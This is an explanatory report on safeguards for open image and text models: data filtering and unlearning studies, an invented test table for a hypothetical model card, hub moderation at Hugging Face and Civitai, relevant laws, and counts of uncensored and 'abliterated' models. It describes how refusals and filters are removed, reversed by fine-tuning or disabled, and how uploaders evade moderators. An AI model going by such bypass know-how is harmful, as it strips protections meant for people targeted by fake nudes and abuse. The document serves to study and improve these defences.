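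A filtered model can still use dangerous information if the user supplies it in the prompt. A safeguard added after training helped with this, but no combination of safeguards the researchers tried withstood both further training and supplied information at once. They admit that 10,000 training steps isn't many for someone who already has the equipment. Finding good training material may be the greater obstacle. The research collection they used as a harmless substitute and its tests cost over $200,000 to create.

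In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its other abilities suffered little.

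Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much training data as it did for a model that had undergone unlearning. With document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as much, far less than the tenfold difference O'Brien and colleagues found. The two experiments used different subjects, model sizes and comparison safeguards, so it isn't clear which figure a developer should expect.

Filtering seems to work better on larger models, which is encouraging because they would otherwise learn more dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford found this for text, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained on protein sequences. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins without harming their performance on other proteins.

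Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction, and found no substantial difference between them in biology. The remaining data may have been enough for gpt-oss to learn most of the subject.

It's also unclear how far these results apply to fake nudes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that data filtering works less well against dispositions such as toxicity because these don't depend on precise facts from a few documents. Making a nude picture of a coworker doesn't depend on such facts either. As Black Forest Labs points out, an image generator can combine lawful features into an unlawful picture, so a developer might have to remove nearly all nudity from the data. Removing it would suit the coat studio but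 not the artists' website.

Unlearning would be more convenient, since a developer could use it after a test reveals a problem. Proud and Fram tested a range of methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and none removed an ability both selectively and durably. Five of their edited models lost much of their skill in Perl without much damage to related skills, but all five regained at least half of what they had lost after training on eight examples. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that people can reverse unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

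Proud and Fram also show that a test made up only of direct questions can miss knowledge a model still has. They trained models to refuse certain geography questions, and the models refused all 159 in the test. But when the researchers asked about possible answers one at a time, the models identified the right answer in 91% of the cases where it was included, compared with 96% for the original model.

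All these experiments used harmless substitutes or indirect measures, mostly on fairly small models. They suggest that filtering the training data is the best protection for a copy without a safety filter, but the developer has to decide to do this before training, when there is no model to test. A small company that builds on somebody else's model can only choose a base model whose developer filtered the data, and check the result.

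### A results table for the card

The coat studio could report the four tests as follows. The figures are invented, and the first two rows repeat the 200 attempts in its earlier card entry. "Violations" are pictures that show the person in the photograph undressed.

| Condition | What the testers counted | Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Attempts that produced a violation | 31 of 200 | 15.5% | 11% to 21% |
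| Filtered model | The same attempts, with violations the filter missed | 6 of 200 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| Filtered model | Ordinary coat requests that the filter blocked | 3 of 500 | 0.6% | 0.2% to 1.7% |
| Filter alone | Labelled nude pictures that it missed | 48 of 400 | 12.0% | 9% to 16% |
| Filter alone | Labelled harmless pictures that it flagged | 14 of 2,000 | 0.7% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| Modified model, no filter | Attempts that produced a violation | 118 of 200 | 59.0% | 52% to 66% |
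| Modified model, no filter | Ordinary coat requests with a usable result | 94 of 100 | 94.0% | 88% to 97% |

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each result. They don't cover other sources of error, such as testers trying too narrow a range of prompts or people disagreeing about what counts as undressed, so the card should also report how many people labelled each picture and how often they agreed.

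The filter missed 12% of the labelled nudes and 19% of the model's own violations (6 of 31). It may work less well on the studio's pictures, but with only 31 of them the confidence interval runs from 9% to 36%, so the difference could easily be chance. The studio would need several hundred violating pictures from its own model to find out. The 3% for the filtered model may also be too low, because the testers ran the filter over saved pictures and so could not adapt to it.

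The result for the modified model depends on how hard the testers tried, so it needs a note such as "two outside testers, three days, one consumer graphics card". Testers with more time would probably have got above 59%. If the studio can't afford this test, it should keep the row and write "not tested", because a deployer might otherwise assume the 15.5% still holds after fine-tuning.

Changing the filter's threshold requires repeating only the tests that involve the filter, while changing the model's weights requires repeating every test except the one of the filter alone.

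## Moderating models on the sites that host them

After testing a model, the developer usually uploads it to a hub, whose staff can't repeat those tests for every upload. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Moderators therefore mostly judge a model by its page and by what users tell them.

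### From a report to a removal

The company Protect AI automatically scans models on Hugging Face for malicious code, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scan protects the downloader's computer but doesn't test what pictures the model can make, so a LoRA for making fake nudes of a real woman could pass it.

Hosting sites can scan images more easily than model weights. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) reports that in 2023 Civitai sent every uploaded image to Amazon's Rekognition software, which flags mature content. Civitai also rates images on a scale from PG to XXX and can blur the explicit ones. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) compared these ratings with OpenAI's moderation service on several thousand paid requests that included sample images. The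 two agreed on 77% of requests when R and above counted as unsafe, and on 84% when R counted as safe. R covers partial nudity and graphic violence, so part of the disagreement is about what should count as unsafe, which a more accurate classifier wouldn't resolve.

Users can also report a model. On Hugging Face, they choose a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and write a description, and the site then opens a public discussion, according to its help page on moderation. This works well for a racist chatbot, because the developer can reply and other users can add evidence, but a woman who reports a model of herself may draw more people to the page. In a July 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company how such a person could notify it.

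If a report seems justified, staff can act without removing the model. Hugging Face says they can show it less often in feeds, ask its owner to make it private, gate it (make people request access) or disable access. Gorwa and Veale suspect that some gates are "friction theatre", because hubs did not verify the contact details that people entered. Hugging Face can also suspend or close the uploader's account, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive of the company's rules as of August 2026.

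A developer who disagrees with a moderation decision can complain to Hugging Face or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. In a copyright dispute, the developer can send a counter-notification, and the person who made the copyright complaint then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Many hobbyists can't afford a legal fight. GitHub, the software-hosting site, set up a $1 million defence fund for developers after it removed and then restored youtube-dl, a video downloader that the recording industry had complained about.

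### Content and tool

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than photographs or posts because a model is both content and a tool. It is content because people can extract material from it. GPT-J, an open text model, has memorized at least 1% of its training data. A model can also produce material that was not in the data in that form, such as a biography assembled from scattered facts. A moderator can review a reported photograph, but nobody can review everything a model might produce.

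The same model can be used for research and for abuse. A hub can judge it by its intended use, by misuse that has already happened, or by what it could do. Gorwa and Veale consider intended use easiest to assess, since a moderator can read it in the model card or infer it from the title and description. Evidence of misuse has to come from outside the hub. Judging by capability alone would probably rule out most good image generators, because with enough effort someone could use almost any of them to make a fake nude.

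Their case study of GPT-4chan shows how these standards can conflict. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher with a YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J on a published collection of over 130 million posts from a 4chan board notorious for far-right hate. He ran the model as a chatbot on the same board, where it posted more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on its page. A graduate student tried it four times with harmless tweets. One reply was a single racial slur, and another, to a sentence about climate change, was a conspiracy theory about Jews.

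Hugging Face had no content policy that covered this. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to let the model stay if Kilcher added more disclaimers about its problems and disabled the demo and one-click deployment. These changes would have stopped casual visitors from using the model there, but anyone able to run it could still have downloaded the file.

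One user objected to moderation, arguing that "a model is a tool", and researchers could use such a model to study how to detect toxic speech. But Hugging Face's staff couldn't find a licence or access rule that would ensure people used it only for research, so they blocked downloads and left the page online. More disclaimers would have warned readers but wouldn't have stopped anyone from running another hate bot.

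Hugging Face has also removed models for breaching a licence. In 2023 it took down one that apparently generated singing in a synthetic version of Xi Jinping's voice. Staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which forbids political and religious activities. It isn't clear who complained. Gorwa and Veale are sceptical of hubs enforcing whatever terms a developer writes. This case supports their view, because the model could also have produced satire that is legal in many countries.

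### What reporters and moderators read

A model card can count for or against a model because it is the easiest evidence to find of what the developer intended. For example, GitHub kept faceswap, a program that puts one person's face on another's body in a video. Its developers wrote in the README that it was not for inappropriate content. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs. DeepNude had a much narrower purpose, so the README doesn't fully explain why GitHub treated the two programs differently. A disclaimer is also easy to write, and some of faceswap's contributors worked on it from anonymous accounts, which suggests they knew people would misuse it.

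Labels depend on uploaders too. Adding Hugging Face's "Not For All Audiences" tag to a model card makes a warning appear before the page opens. Other users can propose the tag, but the model's authors have to accept it. In its 2023 rules, Civitai promised human review of new images from models marked as representing a real person or a minor. Uploaders apparently had to mark the models themselves, and people who want to make fake nudes have an obvious reason not to do so.

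Some uploaders hide what a model is for. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model of a young actress, stored in a directory full of models clearly intended for pornography. The model's file name did not mention pornography, so a moderator who checked only the name could easily miss its purpose. Many other uploaders are open about a model's purpose. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfakes on Demand* identified deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai from their names, descriptions and tags, and 96% of those models targeted women.

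A hub could run the same kind of search every day. Gorwa and Veale suggest scanning cards for keywords and hiring staff to look for problem models. But a keyword scan would miss an undressing model with a blank card, and it would flag the invented coat studio's card, which reports how often testers managed to get the model to undress someone. If hubs removed models for reporting such results, developers would soon stop reporting them, so a person needs to check whether a card advertises a misuse or reports a test for it.

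How a model is advertised seems to affect whether Hugging Face removes it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the hub removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the hub hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards, and many are still there.

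Gorwa and Veale propose "evidence packs" to make reports more useful. These are standard forms that set out what a hub needs to know before it acts. A pack for the try-on model might include the version, prompts, settings and results, but a pack about CSAM couldn't legally include a test image.

### The rules of Hugging Face and Civitai

| Subject | Hugging Face, 2026 | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | No sexual content without their explicit consent | No models of real people since May 2025 |
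| Minors | No sexual content involving them | No sexual content involving them, including some cartoons (2023 rules) |
| Labels | One warning tag, set in the card | Five levels for images, from PG to XXX |
| Before uploading | Take "appropriate steps" against use for CSAM or pro-terror material | Mark models of real people or minors (2023 rules) |

ConductAtlas notes that Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate material beyond its list of forbidden content as the technology changes, with consent as a guiding principle. This lets staff respond to new kinds of abuse but makes their decisions harder for developers to predict.

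Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Under the rules it introduced in 2023, users could share models of real people but could not post sexual or suggestive pictures of them. This was hard to enforce because anyone could download a model of an actress and combine it with a pornographic one on their own computer. Civitai also let users pay others to make models and pictures. Ghosh and colleagues found that 323 of the 4,847 requests posted between October 2023 and January 2025 were for models or pictures of real people, and some of these were for explicit material despite the ban.

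Payment companies then helped to change the rules. Civitai sells its own currency, so it needs a company to process card payments. In April 2025, citing pressure from payment companies, it banned some extreme content, such as depictions of incest, and began requiring details of how the most explicit pictures were generated. Its card processor still dropped it the following month. Civitai then banned all models of real people, telling users it had to do so to continue talks with new payment partners. It deleted at least 50,000 models as a result, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

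Gorwa and Veale had already suggested using payments to pressure hubs that refuse to moderate. This pressure evidently works quickly, but a payment company doesn't have to publish its criteria or hear appeals, and it may force out legal erotic art along with fake nudes.

Civitai's ban is also easier to apply than Hugging Face's rule. A moderator only has to recognize that a model depicts a real person, while Hugging Face's staff have to decide whether the model is for sexual content and whether the person agreed. But Civitai's simpler rule removes harmless models too, such as one for political cartoons.

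### Labels and access controls, or removal

Hubs generally prefer to keep a model that has some legitimate use. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes the company's alternatives to removal, including warning tags, better model cards for popular models and licences that restrict harmful uses. GitHub offers a good precedent. It hosts Metasploit, a collection of tools for breaking into computers, because security testers use it to find weaknesses before criminals do. But in 2021 it removed code that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software, and security researchers protested that publishing such code after a fix is released is normal practice.

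Defenders of open hosting also argue that a repository is not a "nudify" service. According to The Next Web, they say that anyone who blames Hugging Face for what its users do must also blame GitHub and every cloud company, and that safeguards belong in the model and in the law.

This defence is weaker for Spaces, the demos that people can use on Hugging Face without installing anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin tested nine models behind leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a six-word prompt asking for the same picture topless, and seven of the nine produced the image.

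Bouchaud and Semenzin also set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, and 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognizable public figures. They call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use. That claim seems too strong, since one week on their own Spaces can't establish the rate elsewhere, and a language model did most of the classifying. But even a much lower rate would mean many people try to use ordinary-looking tools for abuse.

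Critics can fairly reply that a warning label, like a removable filter, does nothing to help a woman whose photographs are used to make pornography. Labels seem adequate for models that produce legal adult art, but they are a poor response to a model made to produce pornography of an identifiable woman. It's hard to see what legitimate use would be lost by removing such a model.

### Filters on hosted models, and copies

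Unlike the developer, a hub can require a filter wherever it supplies the computing, even if the model's licence doesn't require one. Civitai's terms, for example, applied its content rules to images generated on the site from November 2023. Hugging Face mostly leaves filtering to whoever builds the Space. Bouchaud and Semenzin had a language model read the code of nearly 500 popular Spaces, and only 3% showed evidence of checking outputs, while none checked prompts or uploaded pictures.

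The true share of Spaces with a filter may be somewhat higher, because Diffusers can run the Safety Checker even if a Space's own code does not mention it. Still, the tests of the nine models suggest that most popular image editors lack an effective safeguard.

Hugging Face has reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform isn't technically possible, and the Joint Economic Committee letter asks whether the company has tried. The claim is plausible for 1.5 million Spaces that run different code, but much less convincing for the few hundred most popular image editors. Hugging Face could require those to use an approved filter, or keep them offline until someone has reviewed them.

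Hubs can also look for copies of models they have removed by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Identical files have the same hash, so if Civitai shared the hashes of the models it deleted, Hugging Face could automatically block anyone who uploaded the same files. Tracing deleted models is feasible, since 404 Media found about 5,000 of Civitai's on Hugging Face using a researchers' spreadsheet. But changing even one number in the weights changes the hash, so hash matching stops only people who upload the original file.

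When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case they disappeared. Announcing a ban in advance gives other users time to do the same, so a hub may do better to block downloads before explaining the ban.

### Which laws reach models

Legislators have mostly written the rules on fake intimate images with pictures in mind. A hub may therefore have to remove a sample image within two days but be free to keep hosting the model that made it.

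| Law | Pictures on a hub | Models on a hub |
|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Apparently not covered |
| EU Digital Services Act | Prompt action once the hub knows a picture is illegal | The same, if the model itself counts as illegal content |
| EU AI Act ban | Not its subject | Covers providers and deployers of AI systems; unclear for hubs |
| British law | Removal of intimate fakes within 48 hours | Can reach models that produce CSAM |
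| Australian online safety rules | Duties to deter and respond to the worst material | Duties written specifically for hubs |

The Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, and its removal duty took effect a year later. The duty covers sites that mainly carry material from their users, which probably includes model hubs, and requires reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. However, it applies to "intimate visual depictions", and a file of weights isn't one, even if its only purpose is to generate them.

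The EU's Digital Services Act makes a host liable if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly. The Act sets no fixed deadline for removal, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). The host's knowledge has to be specific enough for a careful business to recognize the problem. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a complaint meets this standard if someone has to run scientific tests to verify it, as is often necessary with models. The strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and in 2023 Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably too small to qualify.

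The AI Act's ban covers providers and deployers. A hub that only stores a model doesn't fit easily into either group, though its position might be weaker when it also runs the model in a Space. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. After the AI Forensics report, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). The Commission said it was examining the findings (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*).

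British law on CSAM goes further in covering the model itself. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers data "capable of conversion" into an indecent computer-made photograph of a child, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some generative models could meet that description. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, more directly criminalises making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to create CSAM. This would cover a LoRA trained for the purpose, but probably not a general model such as Stable Diffusion.

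Australia regulates hubs most explicitly. According to eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026), a "model distribution platform" may have to forbid the worst material, enforce that rule, respond promptly to reports and require uploaders to reduce the risk that their models will generate CSAM or pro-terror material. Hugging Face added the clause about "appropriate steps" to its policy because of these duties, after eSafety warned that Australians were using models from the site to make sexual images of children, including real children. If Hugging Face learns of a breach and doesn't act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

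## What happens to cards and filters after release

When a hub deletes a model, copies often remain on other hubs and on people's computers, and these may lack the original card or filter. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs, including Civitai and Hugging Face, for image models advertised for uses that the hubs' policies prohibit or restrict, such as sexual content, pictures of real people and gore. They turned these uses into 99 search terms, then used GPT-5 to review the title, tags, description and sample pictures of the models they found. By the end of May 2026, they had identified 23,947 models whose pages advertised them for at least one of these uses.

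The definition is broad because it includes any use that at least one of seven hubs restricts (the eighth, an archive site, publishes no policy). The largest group, 17,499 models, is for sexualized poses, camera angles and props, which only three of the seven hubs restrict. Another 1,105 are for sexual content involving minors, which most of the hubs forbid. About 38% of the models are for content that infringes intellectual property, such as pictures of a cartoon character. Many of the sexual models are probably legal and allowed on the hub where their developers posted them. The total also counts each version and copy separately, and 9,760 of the entries are copies from another hub.

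Two people checked GPT-5's classification of 500 models. About 88% of the uses it reported were correct, and it found about 94% of the uses it should have reported. Some of its mistakes came from misreading accurate cards. For example, one developer had discouraged people from using a model for political manipulation, but GPT-5 recorded this as an advertised use.

The modified models generally do what they are advertised to do, but the base models can already do much of it. Wang and colleagues tested 170 modified models and 18 base models, using another AI model to score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts matching the modified models' advertised uses, the modified models averaged 3.42 and the base models 3.07.

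### Few modified image models include a filter

Of the 23,947 models, 22,806 are LoRAs, which don't normally include a filter because they are only add-ons to a base model. The other 1,141 are full models, which could include one. Wang and colleagues found the Safety Checker in only 45 of these (4%), and eight of the 45 came with example code for disabling it.

Many of the other developers probably never had a filter to delete, because newer generators such as SDXL run without the Safety Checker by default. Only about a fifth of the 23,947 models are based on Stable Diffusion 1 or 2. If the same is true of the full models, about 230 of them could have inherited the checker, and 45 would be about a fifth of those. That share is still low, but this is hardly surprising for models that people mostly use to make sexual pictures.

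The number of these models that run with a filter may be even lower than 45, because the user's software can ignore a filter that came with the download.

Wang and colleagues also tested the Safety Checker on six of the modified models, apparently with two prompts for each of 17 kinds of restricted use. It flagged 34 of 204 attempts, or 17%. A low overall rate was to be expected, because the checker covers only nudity and sex, and only 60 of the attempts used sexual prompts. If all 34 flags were for sexual prompts, it flagged 57% of those 60 attempts.

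Four newer safety methods flagged 88% to 96% of the attempts. The test had no harmless prompts, so it didn't show whether these methods also interfere with many ordinary requests. Flagging an attempt didn't always make the picture much safer. One method flagged 89% of attempts but reduced the average harmfulness score only from 3.38 to 3.14, while the best method reduced it to 2.19.

### What the cards are used for

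Most of the modified models have a page with practical information. About 92% name the base model, and 77% list trigger words, which a user types to activate what the model has learned. Information about training data is much rarer. Only 26 of the 621 models on Hugging Face have the site's dataset field filled in, and the other hubs have no such field. A user can learn how to run a model, but usually can't tell whose pictures its developer trained it on.

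A few cards are disturbingly open about where the developer got pictures of the person the model imitates. Wang and colleagues found 16 that listed the person's social media accounts as a source. Advocates of model cards ask for this kind of disclosure, but here it mostly reassures customers that the likeness will be good.

Other cards contain disclaimers. *Deepfakes on Demand*, which examined models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, found that some uploaders asked others not to make or publish explicit pictures but described no filter or training to prevent it. None of the cards it examined mentioned the consent of the person depicted.

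Many cards are also advertisements. Wang and colleagues found links to outside sites in 5,405 cards, most often to sites where people pay for access to better models or pictures. One group of 668 models, spread over three hubs, was connected mainly by two shared documents. The first listed, with prices, 649 characters and art styles for which customers could order a new model, and the second showed 914 completed orders.

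Some developers write their cards with moderators in mind. The names of 66 models disguise sexual or violent words, for example by replacing letters with digits, so that a keyword search will miss them. Four developers added a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the cards of 12 models so that a strictly moderated site might remove any copy uploaded without permission.

Cards are most often missing from the archives. The archive site stores many of its files on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced some of them to 942 repositories (storage pages). Of these, 62% had no model card and another 18.47% had an empty one. Only about 12% carried Hugging Face's warning tag for adult content.

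The missing cards probably matter more to moderators than to people who download the files. The archive site has an information page for each model, so its visitors can still see what they are downloading. Someone who finds a repository on Hugging Face sees a list of file names, which makes it harder to know what to report. Writing proper cards would also take a lot of work, since about a third of the repositories hold more than 100 model files each, and two hold the same 9,982 files.

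### Models of real people before Civitai's ban

*Deepfakes on Demand* found that by December 2024, uploaders on Civitai had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity", and people had downloaded these models 14.9 million times. One of them imitated a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, so the tag wasn't used only for celebrities. The researchers chose not to generate images for ethical reasons, so they don't know how many of the models produce convincing or sexual ones.

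These models came from 2,804 uploaders, about half of whom had shared only one. The most active had shared 975, so banning that account would have removed less than 3% of the total. Making a new model is also easy. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 pictures, and one tutorial promised results in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

People who couldn't or didn't want to make a model could pay for one in Civitai's marketplace. Ghosh and colleagues found that 62% of requests there were for LoRAs, which buyers can reuse, and that the average payment was only $5 to $6. Of the 323 requests for real people, 289 targeted women. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of these requests, so watching frequent requesters might help moderators somewhat.

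Civitai displayed a notice on some of these requests. The notice allowed only work-safe pictures and non-commercial use, and explained how the person depicted could ask for removal. It appeared on about 86% of the non-explicit requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58%). The second rate is uncertain because there were so few explicit requests (the 95% interval is roughly 39% to 76%), but the notice does seem to have been missing more often from explicit requests.

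In August 2024, Civitai banned all marketplace requests for content depicting real people. Ghosh and colleagues still found such requests after the ban, and some remained on the site when they wrote their paper. Their data end in January 2025, before Civitai extended the ban to models of real people, so the data can't show whether enforcement improved after that.

### Copies after a rule change

On 23 April 2025 Civitai tightened its content rules, and the next day many of its models appeared on the archive site. Wang and colleagues found that 62% of the models dated April 2025 across all eight hubs were on the archive site, and that 79% of those were dated 24 April and came from Civitai.

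It seems more likely that the archive site copied the models in bulk than that developers moved them there. All of the site's 8,318 entries in the study are copies from other hubs, and it's hard to imagine so many developers acting on the same day. Wang and colleagues describe a migration and suggest that the new rules may have influenced developers' choice of hub, but developers don't seem to have left Civitai, where 451 of the study's new models appeared in April and 446 in May. The timing doesn't prove that the rules caused the copying, because an archive that happened to expand that week would have produced the same pattern.

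Copies on an archive site made later removals from Civitai less effective. Of the archive's 8,318 entries, 997 (11.99%) were for models no longer on Civitai but still available through the archive. Wang and colleagues describe these models as banned, though uploaders may have withdrawn some themselves. Copying between hubs is also routine when no ban is expected. On SeaArt, another hub, 93% of the models in the study came from Civitai.

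Civitai alone had more than 34,000 models of real people at the end of 2024. It banned them in May 2025, and a year later Wang and colleagues found only 935 on all eight hubs, including the archive site. The true number in 2026 is probably well above 935, because the earlier study collected every model with a certain tag, while Wang and colleagues searched for 99 terms and used a classifier that sometimes missed people's names. Still, a difference this large suggests that the ban greatly reduced the number of such models that people can easily find.

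Journalists traced about 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face, at most about a tenth of what Civitai removed. Many more copies may be untraced, but a model that few people know how to find is less dangerous than one on the front page of a popular site. Any of the 5,000 that depict a real woman can still harm her.

### Counts of uncensored text models

For text models, researchers have mostly counted copies that lack trained-in refusals, since guard models usually come as separate downloads. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started with models on Hugging Face that they knew to be censored or uncensored, then used software to trace other models that people had built from these or trained on the same data. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*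 (2026), 10a Labs also began with keywords but used GPT-5 to separate original models from compressed copies, which need less memory. Michigan Public's news report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives a figure only for "abliterated" models, whose weights someone has edited directly to remove refusals.

| Source | Date of count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 uncensored models |
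| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 repositories |
| 10a Labs | Early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024 |

The totals don't form a trend because each source counted something different. Lin and colleagues counted models that never had refusals to remove, including the most downloaded model on their list. They also classified some properly safety-trained models as uncensored because the models' cards warned of unpredictable output, the same kind of mistake GPT-5 made with image models. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean anyone removed a safeguard. 10a Labs didn't have people check GPT-5's classifications.

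All the counts include many near-duplicates. Compressed copies made up about three quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found. The number of distinct, deliberately altered models is therefore probably in the low thousands.

Removing refusals usually works, though not completely. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues used different requests and counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as compliance. They measured 69% for altered models and 23% for unaltered ones.

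Removing refusals from open models has become easier. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, when they began using a new tool that removes refusals with a single command. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month.

### Who spreads the copies

The originals in the 10a Labs data average 2.4 compressed copies each, most of them made by people other than the original's creators. Three accounts made 52% of them. Downloads are concentrated too. In Sokhansanj's data, 20 of the 1,303 accounts received 86% of the 43 million downloads.

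Hugging Face could apparently affect a large share of the supply of uncensored models by acting against a few accounts. By the time 10a Labs published its report, one of the three accounts and its models had disappeared from the site. But another had converted more than 26,000 models, few of them uncensored, so closing it would mostly have removed ordinary models. Others could also take over the work, because much of it is automatic. 10a Labs reports that copies of models remain on other accounts and sites after a removal, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

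Labelling lagged behind copying, and only 16.52% of the models that Lin and colleagues identified had Hugging Face's tag for adult content. They describe the tag as the hub flagging violations of its policy, but uploaders can add it to their own model cards, so the figure probably reflects uploaders' habits more than moderation.

### Apps built on modified models

Apps built on a model give some idea of what people did with it after downloading it. Lin and colleagues found 229 projects on GitHub that used uncensored text models. Most were harmless tools for running a model at home, and only 14 were designed for erotic role-play or stories, which the researchers classed as malicious. 10a Labs later found 1,643 projects and classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and writing malware.

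Malicious use may have grown, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. Two people reviewed the projects in the first study, whereas 10a Labs relied on a classifier that nobody had checked against human judgement. The second search was also much wider. About 16% of the 1,643 projects process documents, and their developers may only have wanted a model that doesn't refuse to summarize a crime report.

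Ease of installation seems to have mattered more than the number of available models. New apps rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the new removal tool appeared, and 10a Labs links it to a popular registry that lets people install a model with one command. An uncensored model that is awkward to install may therefore do much less harm than its place in these counts implies.

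Lin and colleagues also identified 52 websites that used uncensored text models, mostly for erotic role-play. Of these, 25 used a model commercially even though its licence restricted commercial use. Such sites probably also ignore licences that require a filter, though the study didn't look at that.

Image models reach the public in similar ways. Wang and colleagues found 1,102 GitHub projects that used at least one of the models in their study, but judged only 15 to be designed for harmful services. Many of the others are general image-making tools. Two companies also let customers use 3,930 of the models online without downloading anything. One of the companies offered nearly all of these models. Wang and colleagues don't report whether either company ran a filter, and neither company disclosed how often people used the models.

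Online services that offer text models may be more selective. Sokhansanj found a single uncensored model among 529 on one large service that carries many companies' models.

### Ordinary deployments

All these studies looked for harmful or uncensored models, so it isn't surprising that they found few safeguards. None of them would include the hypothetical coat studio, which downloads a model, reads its card and leaves the filter on. Uncensored text models are also a small share of those available, since Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories when Hugging Face hosted more than 2 million models.

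Part of *Deepfakes on Demand* gives a better idea of what people do with image models in general. It covers 15,349 fairly popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, whatever their purpose, each labelled by hand. About 14% were for imitating real people and 4% had openly sexual names. Allowing for overlap, about 84% fell into neither group. Some of those can no doubt make sexual pictures too, but most people who alter an image generator don't seem to advertise it for abuse.

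None of the studies measured how many ordinary deployments keep a filter. The closest figure is from AI Forensics researchers, who found output checks in 3% of popular Hugging Face Spaces. That figure covers only free demos on one site, so we can't infer from it what shops, schools or hobbyists do on their own computers.

Researchers could survey public websites that use an open image model by sending each one a legal prompt that a nudity filter should block and counting how many block it. Private copies are much harder to study because they run on people's own computers and the developers can't monitor them (WYSU, 2026). Download figures are no substitute for monitoring, because one person may download the same model many times and a website that downloads it once may serve thousands of people.

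Data on the resulting harm are also limited. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people use AI for fraud and non-consensual intimate imagery, but find little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

### If people who misuse models avoid the filter

Even a good survey of filter use could be misleading. Suppose 90% of deployments keep a filter, and that this filter stops 90% of the violations it checks. The share of all violations stopped is

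share of violations attempted on filtered copies × share of those that the filter catches

If misuse is spread evenly across copies, 90% of attempts happen on filtered copies, and a filter that blocks 90% of the attempts it checks stops 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all attempts. But people who want forbidden pictures have a reason to look for an unfiltered copy. If 80% of attempts happen on unfiltered copies, the filter checks only the other 20% and stops 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% of all attempts.

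| For every 1,000 attempts | On filtered copies | Stopped | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
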